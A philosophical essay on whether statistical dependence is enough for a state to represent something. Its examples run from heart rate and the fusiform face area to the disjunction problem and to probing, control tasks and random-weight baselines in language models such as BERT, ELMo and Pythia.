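By this standard, a pulse can become a representation. A doctor who finds that a patient's heart is racing may infer that the patient is frightened. A wristband can measure the pulse through changes in the blood under the skin, and *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* discusses how such sensors might detect anger. Both inferences are more reliable when combined with information about what the person is doing, because a patient whose heart is racing may have just climbed the stairs. These uses make the pulse a representation for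 the doctor or the wearer. But just as a geologist can learn from a rock's layers without the rock using them, a doctor can learn from a pulse whether or not the patient's own body uses it as a representation.

A user inside the body is harder to explain. Tonneau asks who could use an internal representation, since a little person in the head who reads it would need representations of his own. He concludes that we should give up the idea of internal representation. The pacing experiment suggests a less drastic answer, because the insula responds to the heartbeat and helps to change behaviour without being a little person. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) gives a test for this kind of use, which is to alter the state and see whether the information available to later processes changes.

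The experiment passes part of this test, because the mice behaved differently when Hsueh and colleagues altered their pulse. But Ramsey could say that the heartbeat, like a firing pin, only passes an effect along, in this case to the insula. The heartbeat's effect varied with the danger, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a firing pin's effect also varies with whether the gun is loaded.

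*Representation Re-construed* offers a way to separate the two. It proposes that a state represents what reliably causes it only if the state plays a part in a mechanism that produces the behaviour of an organism, or of something we regard as one. We don't normally think of guns as having goals and behaviour of their own, so the firing pin doesn't qualify. The proposal also excludes mechanisms that merely keep the body alive, and before 2023 one might have counted the heartbeat among these. But if a fast pulse helps to make a mouse cautious, it may be part of a mechanism that produces behaviour.

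Even then, it might not represent excitement. The proposal restricts what a state represents to things that matter for the organism's goals, and a mouse deciding whether to enter an exposed place has more use for information about danger than about its own excitement. A doctor taking a patient's pulse, by contrast, may want to know how excited the patient is. On the dependence view, the pulse represents both danger and excitement if it depends on both. In a paced mouse, it also represents the flashing of the LED, even though no part of the animal has any use for information about the flashing.

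## A brain area for faces and objects that look like faces

Few people think that a pulse represents anything in the way a thought does, but many neuroscientists say that the fusiform face area represents faces. This patch of cortex on the underside of the brain responds more strongly to faces than to most other things. Damage to it can impair face recognition while sparing other visual abilities, and Baker and colleagues note that stimulating it electrically makes people see something like a face. The area's activity therefore depends on faces, and the rest of the brain seems to use that activity. But it is hard to say exactly what the area represents and when it misrepresents something.

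Many people see a face in an electrical outlet, with the slots as eyes and the hole below them as a mouth, an experience called pareidolia. Baker and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the fusiform face area responds to such objects exactly as it responds to faces. They took their pictures from *Rapid and Dynamic Processing of Face Pareidolia in the Human Brain* (2020), by Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, and they point out that this study did find differences between the area's responses to faces and to face-like objects. The assumption is therefore false, but it makes the philosophical problem easier to see.

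### Several contents for one response

Suppose we show someone 100 pictures, of which 40 are faces, 10 are objects that look like faces and 50 are other things. The area fires at all the faces and all the look-alikes, and at nothing else. Before we check the area, our uncertainty about whether a picture shows a face is 0.97 bits. If the area is silent, the picture is certainly not a face. If the area fires, which happens half the time, the chance of a face is 80% and 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits, so the area shares 0.61 bits of information with faces. We can do the same calculation for two other possible contents:

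| Possible content | Pictures that fit it | Information shared with the area |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 40 | 0.61 bits |
| Look-alike | 10 | 0.11 bits |
| Face or look-alike | 50 | 1 bit |

On the dependence view, the area represents all three, along with anything else that makes these pictures more or less likely. Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about the light-sensitive cells in the eye. Activity in these cells raises the probability that photons are striking the retina, that the day is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open.

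Simple cells in the visual cortex raise the problem without any illusion, because their firing depends on edges, object boundaries and texture. Suppose that such a cell fires at 30 out of 100 small patches cut from photographs, and that only these 30 have a brighter strip next to a darker one. The strips mark the boundary of an object in 15 of them, belong to the texture of a surface in 10 and form the edge of a shadow in 5. Another 5 patches contain an object boundary too faint to make the cell fire, and the remaining 65 contain none of these features. The cell's firing then shares 0.88 bits of information with the pattern of light and dark, 0.19 bits with texture and 0.16 bits with object boundaries.

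Neuroscientists have disagreed about whether to call these cells edge detectors or orientation filters. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, argues that a theory of representation should accommodate whichever description turns out to explain the cells best, rather than settle the dispute by stipulation. He also thinks the word "detector" is misleading, because a neuron responds more strongly the more closely the input resembles its preferred pattern, rather than simply signaling whether an edge is present. The dependence view accommodates both descriptions, but only because it accepts nearly every description. Baker and colleagues concede that connecting the cell to a particular task requires a stricter concept.

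### A response that is never wrong

Having several possible contents matters because the choice between them determines whether the area makes mistakes. If the area represents faces, it is wrong when it fires at an outlet, but if it represents faces or look-alikes, it is right. If it also fired at the occasional clock, we could add clocks to the list. We can extend the list to cover whatever makes the area fire, so it never has to be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a claim of the form "this or that".

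A defender of the dependence view might answer that the area represents all three contents, so when it fires at an outlet, it is wrong about one and right about the others. But this assumes that firing means "there is a face" and silence means "there isn't", and mutual information doesn't determine what either state means. The cell that matched the lamp on only 10% of occasions carried as much information about it as the one that matched it on 90%. We could describe the first cell as usually wrong, or as usually right in a code where firing means the lamp is off.

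Baker and colleagues illustrate this with glasses whose prisms flip the image that enters the eyes. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on a person's left, straight ahead or on her right, and each position goes with a different state of her visual system. Anyone who knew which state she was in could tell where the object was, so the state carries 1.58 bits about its position. When she puts on the glasses, the state that used to go with objects on the left goes with objects on the right, and vice versa. The state still carries 1.58 bits, because there is still one state for each position. But at first she reaches to the left for a cup on her right. It seems natural to say that her visual system misrepresented the cup's position, even though its state depends on that position as strongly as before.

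Eliasmith borrows the distinction between precision and accuracy from the theory of measurement. Measurements are precise if they agree with each other, and accurate if they are close to the right value on average. A bathroom scale that always reads exactly two kilos too high is precise but inaccurate. Mutual information is more like a measure of precision. Anyone who knows about the scale's error can correct for it, so the reading carries as much information about a person's weight as it would without the error. Similarly, the woman with the glasses could work out where the cup is if her brain took the glasses into account. Her mistake lies in how her brain uses the visual state to move her arm, and Baker and colleagues suggest that, at Level 3, we can count this misuse of good information as a kind of misrepresentation.

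They accept that Level 1 provides no principle for identifying misrepresentation. A neuroscientist can report that the area carries 0.61 bits about faces without such a principle, but she needs one to explain why someone thought there was a face on the wall, because an explanation that appeals to an error requires a content that can be false.

### Counting only the strongest dependence

One repair keeps the theory statistical but lets a state represent only what it depends on most. This allows for error, because a state can sometimes occur without the thing it depends on most. It also gives each state only one content. But if we measure dependence with ordinary mutual information, the repair gives the wrong answer in our example. The area shares 0.61 bits with faces and 1 bit with faces or look-alikes, so under the repaired theory it represents the disjunction and never misrepresents.

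Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, measures dependence differently. Instead of averaging over everything that could happen, Usher considers one state R and one kind of thing S at a time, and calculates

log [P(R | S) / P(R)].

According to Artiga and Sebastián's summary, R represents S if it meets two conditions. First, R must raise the probability of S by a larger factor than it raises the probability of anything else. Since P(R) is the same in every comparison, this means that S must be the thing most likely to produce R. Second, R must raise the probability of S more than any other state does. Under the second condition, a state that responds to all mammals doesn't represent dogs if the brain has another state that responds mainly to dogs.

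On this measure, a disjunction can never score higher than both of its members, because P(R | face or look-alike) is a weighted average of P(R | face) and P(R | look-alike). Suppose the area fires at all 40 faces but only 9 of the 10 look-alikes. The probability of firing is then 100% for a face, 90% for a look-alike and 98% for the disjunction. Faces score highest, so the area makes a mistake each time it fires at a look-alike. Ordinary mutual information would still favour the disjunction, at 0.93 bits against 0.63 for faces. In the original example, however, all three probabilities are 100%, so no candidate scores highest and Usher's first condition gives the area no content.

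The same arithmetic can also select a class that is too narrow. If the area fires at every face seen from the front but misses one profile in twenty, then "face seen from the front" beats "face". There will nearly always be some smaller class to which a state responds a little more reliably, and the second condition rules that class out only if the brain has another state that tracks it better. The theory therefore needs a list of acceptable candidates. Robert Rupert, who defends a similar theory, allows only natural kinds. But Artiga and Sebastián point out that he counts as a natural kind any category useful to a successful science, provided the science is not about mental content, and a great many categories meet that standard.

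In Eliasmith's version of the repair, a state means whatever it depends on most across all the conditions in which the animal might encounter things, but on a particular occasion it refers to whatever it depends on most under the conditions at the time. When the two differ, the state misrepresents. In the blowfly, for example, the firing of a neuron called H1 depends mainly on how fast things move horizontally across the fly's view. If an experimenter flashes a row of lights in quick succession, the neuron fires as though something were moving. Its firing depends most on the flashes under these conditions, but it still means that something is moving, because it depends most on movement overall.

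Similarly, if a cat in poor light activates the state that dogs normally activate, Eliasmith says the state misrepresents the cat. We can't avoid this conclusion by saying the state represents "dogs or cats", because cats activate a different state under most conditions. We also can't say it represents "dogs, or cats in poor light", because Eliasmith thinks it would be contradictory to ask how strongly a state depends, under all conditions, on something that exists only under some of them.

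This answer works for the cat but less well for the outlet. An outlet looks like a face even in good light and from close up, however long someone looks at it. If the fusiform face area responded to look-alikes under all conditions, its strongest dependence would presumably be on "face or look-alike". Eliasmith accepts some results of this kind. In his view, someone who can't distinguish dogs from cats at all makes no mistake by her own standards when she calls a cat a dog, although she does by other people's. He adds that only expressions in a language are disjunctive. A language with a single word for faces and look-alikes could describe the area's content without "or". But most people who see a face in an outlet know that it is an outlet. Eliasmith counts it as an error when a person could have represented something better with the abilities she has, so he could still say that the person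 misrepresents the outlet. He would then be relying on what the whole person can do, not only on what the area depends on.

Eliasmith's theory also accounts for the woman's error when she first puts on the glasses. Her visual state when a cup is on her right is now one that, over her whole life, has nearly always occurred when things were on her left. The state therefore means "left", which is wrong. But people who keep such glasses on can learn to reach in the correct direction. If the old association still dominates her lifetime statistics, the theory implies that the state misrepresents the cup even when she picks it up without difficulty.

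### Why the animal's point of view matters

Eliasmith thinks neuroscientists often overlook errors because of how they run their experiments. To find out what a cell in a monkey's visual cortex represents, an experimenter typically shows the monkey a face and records how the cell responds, which gives the probability of the response given the stimulus. But the monkey has only the response and must work out what is in front of it, so it needs the probability of the stimulus given the response. In our example, the area always fires when there is a face, but a face is present only 80% of the times it fires.

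Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, argues that experimenters who work only from the first probability use their own knowledge to fill in the content. They know they showed the monkey a face, so they say the cell represents that face. The content is then whatever was really there, so the cell can't misrepresent it. If they instead inferred the probable stimulus from the response, the content would be a guess about the world, which could be wrong.

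Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, so we can calculate one from the other if we also know how common the stimuli and the responses are. The change of viewpoint therefore adds no new data, but it does give us a reason to distinguish what a state means from what caused it. It still doesn't tell us whether the area's response means "there is a face" or "there is something that looks like a face", and under the second reading the response would be correct every time.

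### Bees, droneflies and other objections

Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories of strongest dependence still rule out some mistakes that animals plausibly make. The dronefly is a harmless fly that looks like a honeybee, so predators avoid it. Suppose that a predator has a brain state that makes it avoid bees, and that 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies trigger it. If a field contains 40 bees and 60 droneflies, bees trigger the state 24 times and droneflies trigger it 36 times. If the state represents bees, most of its occurrences are therefore errors. But Usher's first condition isn't met, because bees are no more likely to trigger the state than droneflies are. Bees might also evolve to look less like typical bees, since their appearance protects them less when most of the insects that share it are harmless. Droneflies would then trigger the state more reliably than bees, and the theory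 would imply that it represents droneflies.

If the state means "dronefly", it is hard to explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal, though some philosophers might accept that meaning. Another option is that the state represents anything that looks like a bee, but Artiga and Sebastián think this is plausible only for simple animals. People can think about bees, not just about things that look like bees, even if most of the insects they call bees are droneflies.

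Artiga and Sebastián also complain that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a predator's brain state means. This seems less convincing. The probability that a bee will trigger the state doesn't depend on how many bees there are, so Usher's first condition doesn't depend on it either, although his second can. Eliasmith makes a similar point about a bird that sorts everything it sees into cats and other things. Suppose that only 1% of these things are cats, and that the bird's alarm state occurs with 90% of cats and 60% of everything else. The alarm is then false more than 98% of the time, but cats are still more likely than other things to set it off, so Eliasmith's theory implies that it represents cats. This is an advantage, because a bird that often flees from harmless things may live longer than one that waits to be sure.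 The theory allows false alarms to be as common as we like, provided that each kind of harmless thing is less likely than a cat to set off the alarm, a condition that droneflies don't satisfy.

A second objection is that the strongest dependence is usually on something too close to the brain. Faces affect the fusiform face area only through the eyes, and a signal can't gain information about its source as it travels. The area therefore can't share more information with faces than with activity in the eyes and earlier stages of the visual system, and it usually shares less. In our example, that earlier activity determines whether the area fires, so the two share the full bit. A theory of strongest dependence would imply that the area represents activity in another part of the nervous system.

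Eliasmith anticipated this problem and added two conditions. The first is the causal link, which he understands as a transfer of energy. It stops two people looking at the same cat from representing each other's brains. The second excludes anything connected to the state by the brain's own computations, if those computations explain the dependence. This rules out the earlier stages of vision, but still allows someone watching a scan of her own brain to think about what she sees there.

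Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations in terms of representations, so we may need to know which brain states are representations before we can apply the condition. They also say that the condition wrongly excludes brain states that represent other states of the brain or body, and wrongly allows the area to represent photons. Eliasmith's answer about photons is that a state that represents a dog persists after any given photon from the dog has been absorbed, and that the brain also associates the state with properties that only dogs have, such as being vicious. That seems a good reason to say the state represents dogs and not light. But it relies on what the brain does with the state, and it doesn't rule out that the state represents "thing that looks like a dog".

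Perhaps the most serious objection is that a state's correct content is sometimes a disjunction. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still affect the three types of cone in the human eye identically. If colours are ways of reflecting light, as Artiga and Sebastián assume, a state that responds to both surfaces seems to represent one colour or the other. But if one surface is even slightly more likely to trigger the state, a theory of strongest dependence implies that the state represents only that surface's colour and misrepresents the other. Rupert suggested allowing a disjunction when two kinds of thing trigger a state about equally often, and much more often than anything else does. This works for colours, but it also implies that the predator's state represents "bee or dronefly", so responding to a dronefly is not a mistake. The probabilities in the two cases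 can be identical, so no rule based on them alone could allow a disjunction for colours and still count the predator's response to droneflies as a mistake.

The opposite problem arises when several states represent the same thing. One network may track a moving object by sight and another by sound, so that one still works if the other fails. Usher's second condition says that only the state that most raises the probability of a given path can represent that path, so the backup doesn't count as representing it.

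### Adding learning, laws or functions

Other philosophers have tried to explain error by adding something to dependence. Dretske had to, because his requirement of certainty left no room for error. In his 1981 book, he proposed that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when a teacher or the environment corrects the learner's mistakes. Afterwards, the state keeps that content and can occur without the thing it represents.

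Suppose that a child learns about faces from the 40 faces and 50 other things in our example, and never sees a look-alike. During this period the area shares 0.99 bits with faces. No other content shares more, but "face or look-alike" shares exactly as much, because the two classes contain the same pictures. The area would have fired if the child had seen an outlet, which suggests that it never carried the information that there was a face specifically. Artiga and Sebastián say it is widely agreed that Dretske's difficulties reappear in the learning period in this way. It is also hard to say when learning stops.

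Horses cause people to think "horse", and so do cows on a dark night. Fodor argued that the thought is about horses because the second connection depends on the first. If horses did not cause the thought, cows wouldn't either, but horses could still cause it even if people became better at recognizing cows. In the same way, outlets seem to trigger the fusiform face area only because faces do, and someone who learned to ignore outlets could still respond to faces.

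This "asymmetric dependence" has an advantage over statistics because it doesn't depend on how often each thing triggers the state. But to apply it, we need to know what would happen if we broke one connection and left the rest of the brain alone, and we can't learn that directly from recordings. Fodor's test may also fail to rule out "thing that looks like a face" as what the area represents. Faces trigger the area by looking like faces. If things that looked like faces stopped triggering it, faces would presumably stop too, but if real faces changed their appearance, the area might still respond to the old look. By Fodor's test, the area would then represent the look of a face, and its response to outlets would be correct.

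Accounts based on biological function, such as Ruth Millikan's, add a standard that a state can fail to meet. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts survive and spread, and a heart that can't pump still has that function. If the fusiform face area evolved because responding to faces helped our ancestors find and recognize each other, it fails to perform its function when it responds to an outlet. The predator's state can represent bees even if it usually occurs with droneflies, because it helped the predator's ancestors avoid being stung. On these accounts, two states with identical statistics can represent different things if their histories differ.

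Baker and colleagues' Level 2 is less demanding, and requires the researcher to name a task that matters to the organism. If the task is to identify other people, a response to an outlet is an error, whatever the area's evolutionary history. Baker and colleagues also allow for errors in how the rest of the brain reads the area. The findings of Wardle and colleagues suggest that the pattern of activity differs between faces and look-alikes. If so, an ideal observer of the pattern might distinguish all three kinds of picture, which would give it 1.36 bits of information, but a simple readout might still confuse some look-alikes with faces. That error would come from the readout, since the pattern would contain the information needed to avoid it. However, Baker and colleagues say that Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about which task matters.

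A state's function doesn't always determine a single content either. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's internal state represents food or small moving objects, because its ancestors got food by responding to small moving objects. We can likewise ask whether a brain area represents faces or things that look like faces. Functions can also change. Baker and colleagues mention a part of the visual cortex that may have evolved to represent faces and objects but now helps people to read.

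Another worry is that function depends on the past. If a perfect copy of a person came into existence by chance, it would have no history of selection or learning, so its brain states would have no functions. On accounts that base representation on function, those states would not represent anything, even if the copy recognized its "friends" and talked about them. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that a statistical theory fits our intuitions about such cases better and is closer to neuroscientists' practice.

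Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, combine the two approaches. They point out that if a belief only has to be positively correlated with what it is about, it can be false. Correlation alone doesn't tell us whether a belief is about X or about "X or Y", since it may be correlated with both. But they identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead an organism to form a belief about X rather than one about "X or Y". For faces, the relevant circumstances might be the harm from mistaking an outlet for a face and the harm from ignoring a friend.

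Artiga and Sebastián doubt that information plays any important part in a theory of content if a state's function can be to represent something other than what it depends on most. That may go too far, because the fusiform face area could hardly have helped our ancestors to recognize each other if its activity had been independent of faces. But for selection to favour the area, this dependence only had to be strong enough to be useful. The area's activity could have depended more on signals from the eyes, or on the presence of anything with two dark spots above a third.

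## The hidden layers of a neural network

Evolution or learning makes a brain area sensitive to faces, but an artificial neural network can carry information about faces before it has learned anything. On the dependence view, the untrained network already represents faces.

A network that classifies photographs receives each one as a list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of its pixels. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The second layer does the same with the results from the first, and so on up to the output, which might be the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs are mostly right.

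Let X be the photograph and R the activity of a hidden layer. The network computes R from X by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the photograph can work out the activity, and H(R|X) is 0. The mutual information is therefore

I(R;X) = H(R) − H(R|X) = H(R),

which is positive unless the layer responds in the same way to every photograph. This is why Baker and colleagues can say that any non-constant function of some data represents the data. Nothing in the argument mentions training, so it holds equally for a network whose weights are still random. It also holds for single units. A unit that responds to one photograph in a thousand shares about 0.011 bits with the photographs, which is enough.

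The argument shows only that the layer represents the input as a whole. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black or white with equal probability and independently of the other. A unit that copies the left pixel shares 1 bit of information with the picture, but none with the colour of the right pixel or with whether the two pixels differ. In practice, though, a layer with hundreds of units that each mix all the pixels is unlikely to be independent of anything visible in a photograph.

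Yetman objects that machine learning uses the word "representation" too liberally for it to identify a useful kind of state. Wu calls hidden-layer activity a "statistical encoding" and doesn't object to calling it a representation. But Wu distinguishes it from a state that a system uses in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about.

### Why the pixels do at least as well

Each layer of a simple network depends only on the layer before it, so it can keep or lose information about the photograph but never add any. This is the data-processing inequality. If C is whether the photograph shows a cat, X is the pixels and R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive layers, then

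I(C;X) ≥ I(C;R₁) ≥ I(C;R₂) ≥ …

Someone who knows the activity of the first layer can work out the activity of the second, so she can learn from the first anything about cats that she could learn from the second. The first layer therefore carries at least as much information about cats as the second does.

The result is awkward for the dependence view. The raw pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as the last layer of a network built to recognize cats. By this measure, the pixels represent "cat" at least as well as the last layer, which seems the natural place to look for that representation. Excluding the pixels because they are outside the network doesn't solve the problem, since a first layer that merely copied them would count as representing "cat" just as well. So would a copy of the photograph encrypted with a fixed key.

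Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew a similar conclusion about BERT, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. They assumed that BERT never produces the same list for words in two different sentences. If so, one could in principle recover the sentence from the numbers. Let S be the sentence and T some property of its words, such as which are nouns and which are verbs. Then

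I(T;BERT(S)) = I(T;S),

which means that BERT's output carries exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

Researchers have since proved results of this kind for other language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a method for recovering a prompt exactly from a model's hidden states. It also cites a proof that different inputs almost surely produce different hidden states in a transformer, the design behind most language models, when its weights are random. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that the conditions for such a proof hold for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. It notes that the hidden states correspond to only one text, but computing that text efficiently is a separate and harder problem.

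### What a limited reader can extract

The difference between having information and being able to extract it suggests a better account of what the last layer does. The pixels, like the signals leaving the retina, carry information that a simple reader can't extract, and the last layer puts that information in a form the reader can extract.

We can turn this into a measure by first deciding which readers to allow. A reader q looks at a state r and assigns a probability to each value t that the feature might have. Its loss is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) for the values that turn out to be correct, so a reader that is always certain and always right has a loss of 0. If V is the set of allowed readers, the usable information about T in R is

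H(T) − (the lowest loss that any reader in V can reach).

If V contains every possible reader, the lowest loss is H(T|R) and the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains only weak readers, they may be unable to extract some of that information. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, and knew of only one possible attempt, by Xu and colleagues in 2020.

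The two-pixel picture shows how processing can make information more usable. Suppose the network has to detect whether the pixels differ, and its hidden layer has two units. One is active only when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and the other only when the colors are reversed. Each allowed reader computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability.

| | Pixels | Hidden layer |
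|---|---|---|
| Information about the picture | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Information about whether the pixels differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable information about whether the pixels differ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A weighted sum of the pixels is useless for this task, because a white pixel on either side is as likely to have a white neighbour as a black one. A reader limited to such sums can do no better than answer "50%" every time. A reader of the hidden layer only needs to add up the two activities. The hidden layer loses half a bit of information about the picture, since it can't distinguish two black pixels from two white ones, but it gains one bit of usable information about the answer.

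This explains what the last layer does for "cat", but the explanation depends on our choice of readers. If we allow a reader as powerful as the trained network, the pixels are as useful as any layer, because the network itself extracts "cat" from them. Researchers usually allow only readers that compute a weighted sum, partly because most classifiers end with one. Baker and colleagues treat this as a typical Level 2 analysis, so a defender of the dependence view who ranks layers this way is borrowing from a stricter concept. On the dependence view alone, the pixels, or a copy of them, still represent the cat.

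### How probing works

Researchers use probes to find out what information can be extracted from a layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen feature from an internal state, and neuroscientists call it a decoder. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's hidden layer carries information about parts of speech. She takes sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and records the layer's activity at each word. Then she trains the probe to predict the labels from this activity alone and tests it on sentences that were not in the training set. She can check whether the layer reflects context by including words like "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" but a verb in "they love cheese".

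Pimentel and colleagues relate a probe's loss to I(T;R), the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. The loss equals H(T|R) plus a penalty for any difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Because the penalty is never negative, H(T) minus the loss can't exceed I(T;R). A successful probe therefore gives a lower bound on the dependence, apart from errors due to the size of the test set. An unsuccessful one may just be a poor probe.

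But a high score can also mislead, because the probe itself learns during training. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always have label 17. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on this control task.

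They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, another early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organizes words by part of speech. When the probe used only a weighted sum, it identified parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer does better only because it makes individual words easier to recognize.

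Pimentel and colleagues rejected much of this reasoning. They argued that if the aim is to measure mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, whatever its size, and there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the layer encoding the answer. They also saw no reason to penalize memorization, since people learning a language have to memorize words too. A lookup table that stored every word's label would do almost perfectly on the control task, so in their view selectivity merely favours probes that are bad at memorizing.

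The dependence view supports Pimentel and colleagues here. A word's random label is a function of the word, so if ELMo's first layer identifies the word, it carries all the information about the label. The drawback is that the layer then represents a category that Hewitt and Liang made up after ELMo was trained. The same difficulty arises in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain information about random labels.

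Some controls do remove the dependence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track running properties of a sequence, such as whether a count is odd or even. Its control probes are trained on labels from other sequences, so the states carry no information about those labels beyond what the position in the sequence reveals. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%. A control like this shows that the dependence is real. Assigning each word a random label doesn't test for that, but it shows how much a probe can achieve by memorizing.

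Pimentel and colleagues used a different baseline. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Their best probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context added only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque it did worse, leaving 0.36 bits of uncertainty compared with fastText's 0.29. The true uncertainty can't be higher with BERT, because BERT's numbers determine the word and the word determines fastText's numbers. The probes failed to extract all the relevant information from BERT's numbers with the training data they had.

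If the probes had been perfect, the comparison would have measured how much context helps to identify parts of speech in English or Basque, which is a fact about those languages and not about BERT. So Pimentel and colleagues recommended studying how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much information there is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) took a step in this direction by measuring how briefly the labels can be described given the hidden states, counting the effort of learning the probe as part of the description length. Selectivity remains in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a high value as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". It seems safer to treat it as a sign that a limited probe can find the property without memorizing much.

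### Networks that have learned nothing

Another baseline is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

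The paper starts with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at the usual 5% level. These correlations are like those in the salmon, and according to the paper, they should disappear after a correction for multiple tests. A probe could also predict the sentiment of new sentences to some extent, which is harder to dismiss as chance. A random layer scrambles the information about which words a sentence contains without destroying it, and words such as "dreadful" predict sentiment well.

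To find out what training adds, the paper compares probes on a trained network with probes on 100 random versions of it. If k of the random versions do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

(1 + k) / (100 + 1),

so the lowest possible value is about 0.01. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random versions. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers.

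A third experiment tested whether probes could predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The random versions kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to words before any further processing. These alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, the figure dropped to about 38%. The trained model's later layers did clearly better, though most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

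On the dependence view, the random BERT represents the sentiment of a review because its activity depends on that sentiment. The random networks are therefore not false positives, unlike the salmon's brain, which did not depend on the photographs and so did not represent them. Comparing a trained network with a random one undermines the further claim that training produced the information, or that the network computes sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test lack information about parts of speech.

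The same thing happens with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of its own units, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognizable concept. To check, they have a language model read the passages that activate a latent most strongly and describe what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activate the latent.

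In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, particularly in the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance only when the input for each word was fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the activity no longer depended on the words.

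However, latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random models generally stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference because a latent that responds only to "river" is very easy to describe and so scores well. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks. They mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that in language, unlike in chess, much of the structure that people find meaningful can already be seen from which words appear.

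### What a probe for truth might find

A probe can also mislead when the labeled feature correlates with another feature. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents a sentence as true. She labels simple statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" as true or false, then trains a probe on a hidden layer. The probe correctly classifies about 95% of new statements of the same kind. This accuracy doesn't establish that the layer represents truth, because the probe may be detecting another feature that correlates with truth in these statements.

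But the hidden layer might only register whether the names in a sentence often appear together, as "Paris" and "France" do. If this matches the truth for 95% of her statements, a probe that reads it will score 95%. If she then negates the statements, the same probe will be right only 5% of the time, because "Paris is not in France" contains the same familiar pair but is false. If half the statements are negated, the probe will do no better than guessing.

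This state has 0.71 bits of mutual information with the truth of plain statements. It has the same amount with the truth of negated statements, because a signal that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. But in an equal mixture of the two, its mutual information with truth is zero. The dependence view therefore has the odd consequence that whether the state represents truth depends on which sentences the researcher includes. Familiarity is a stand-in for truth here, much as the brightness of the workbench was a stand-in for the robot's position.

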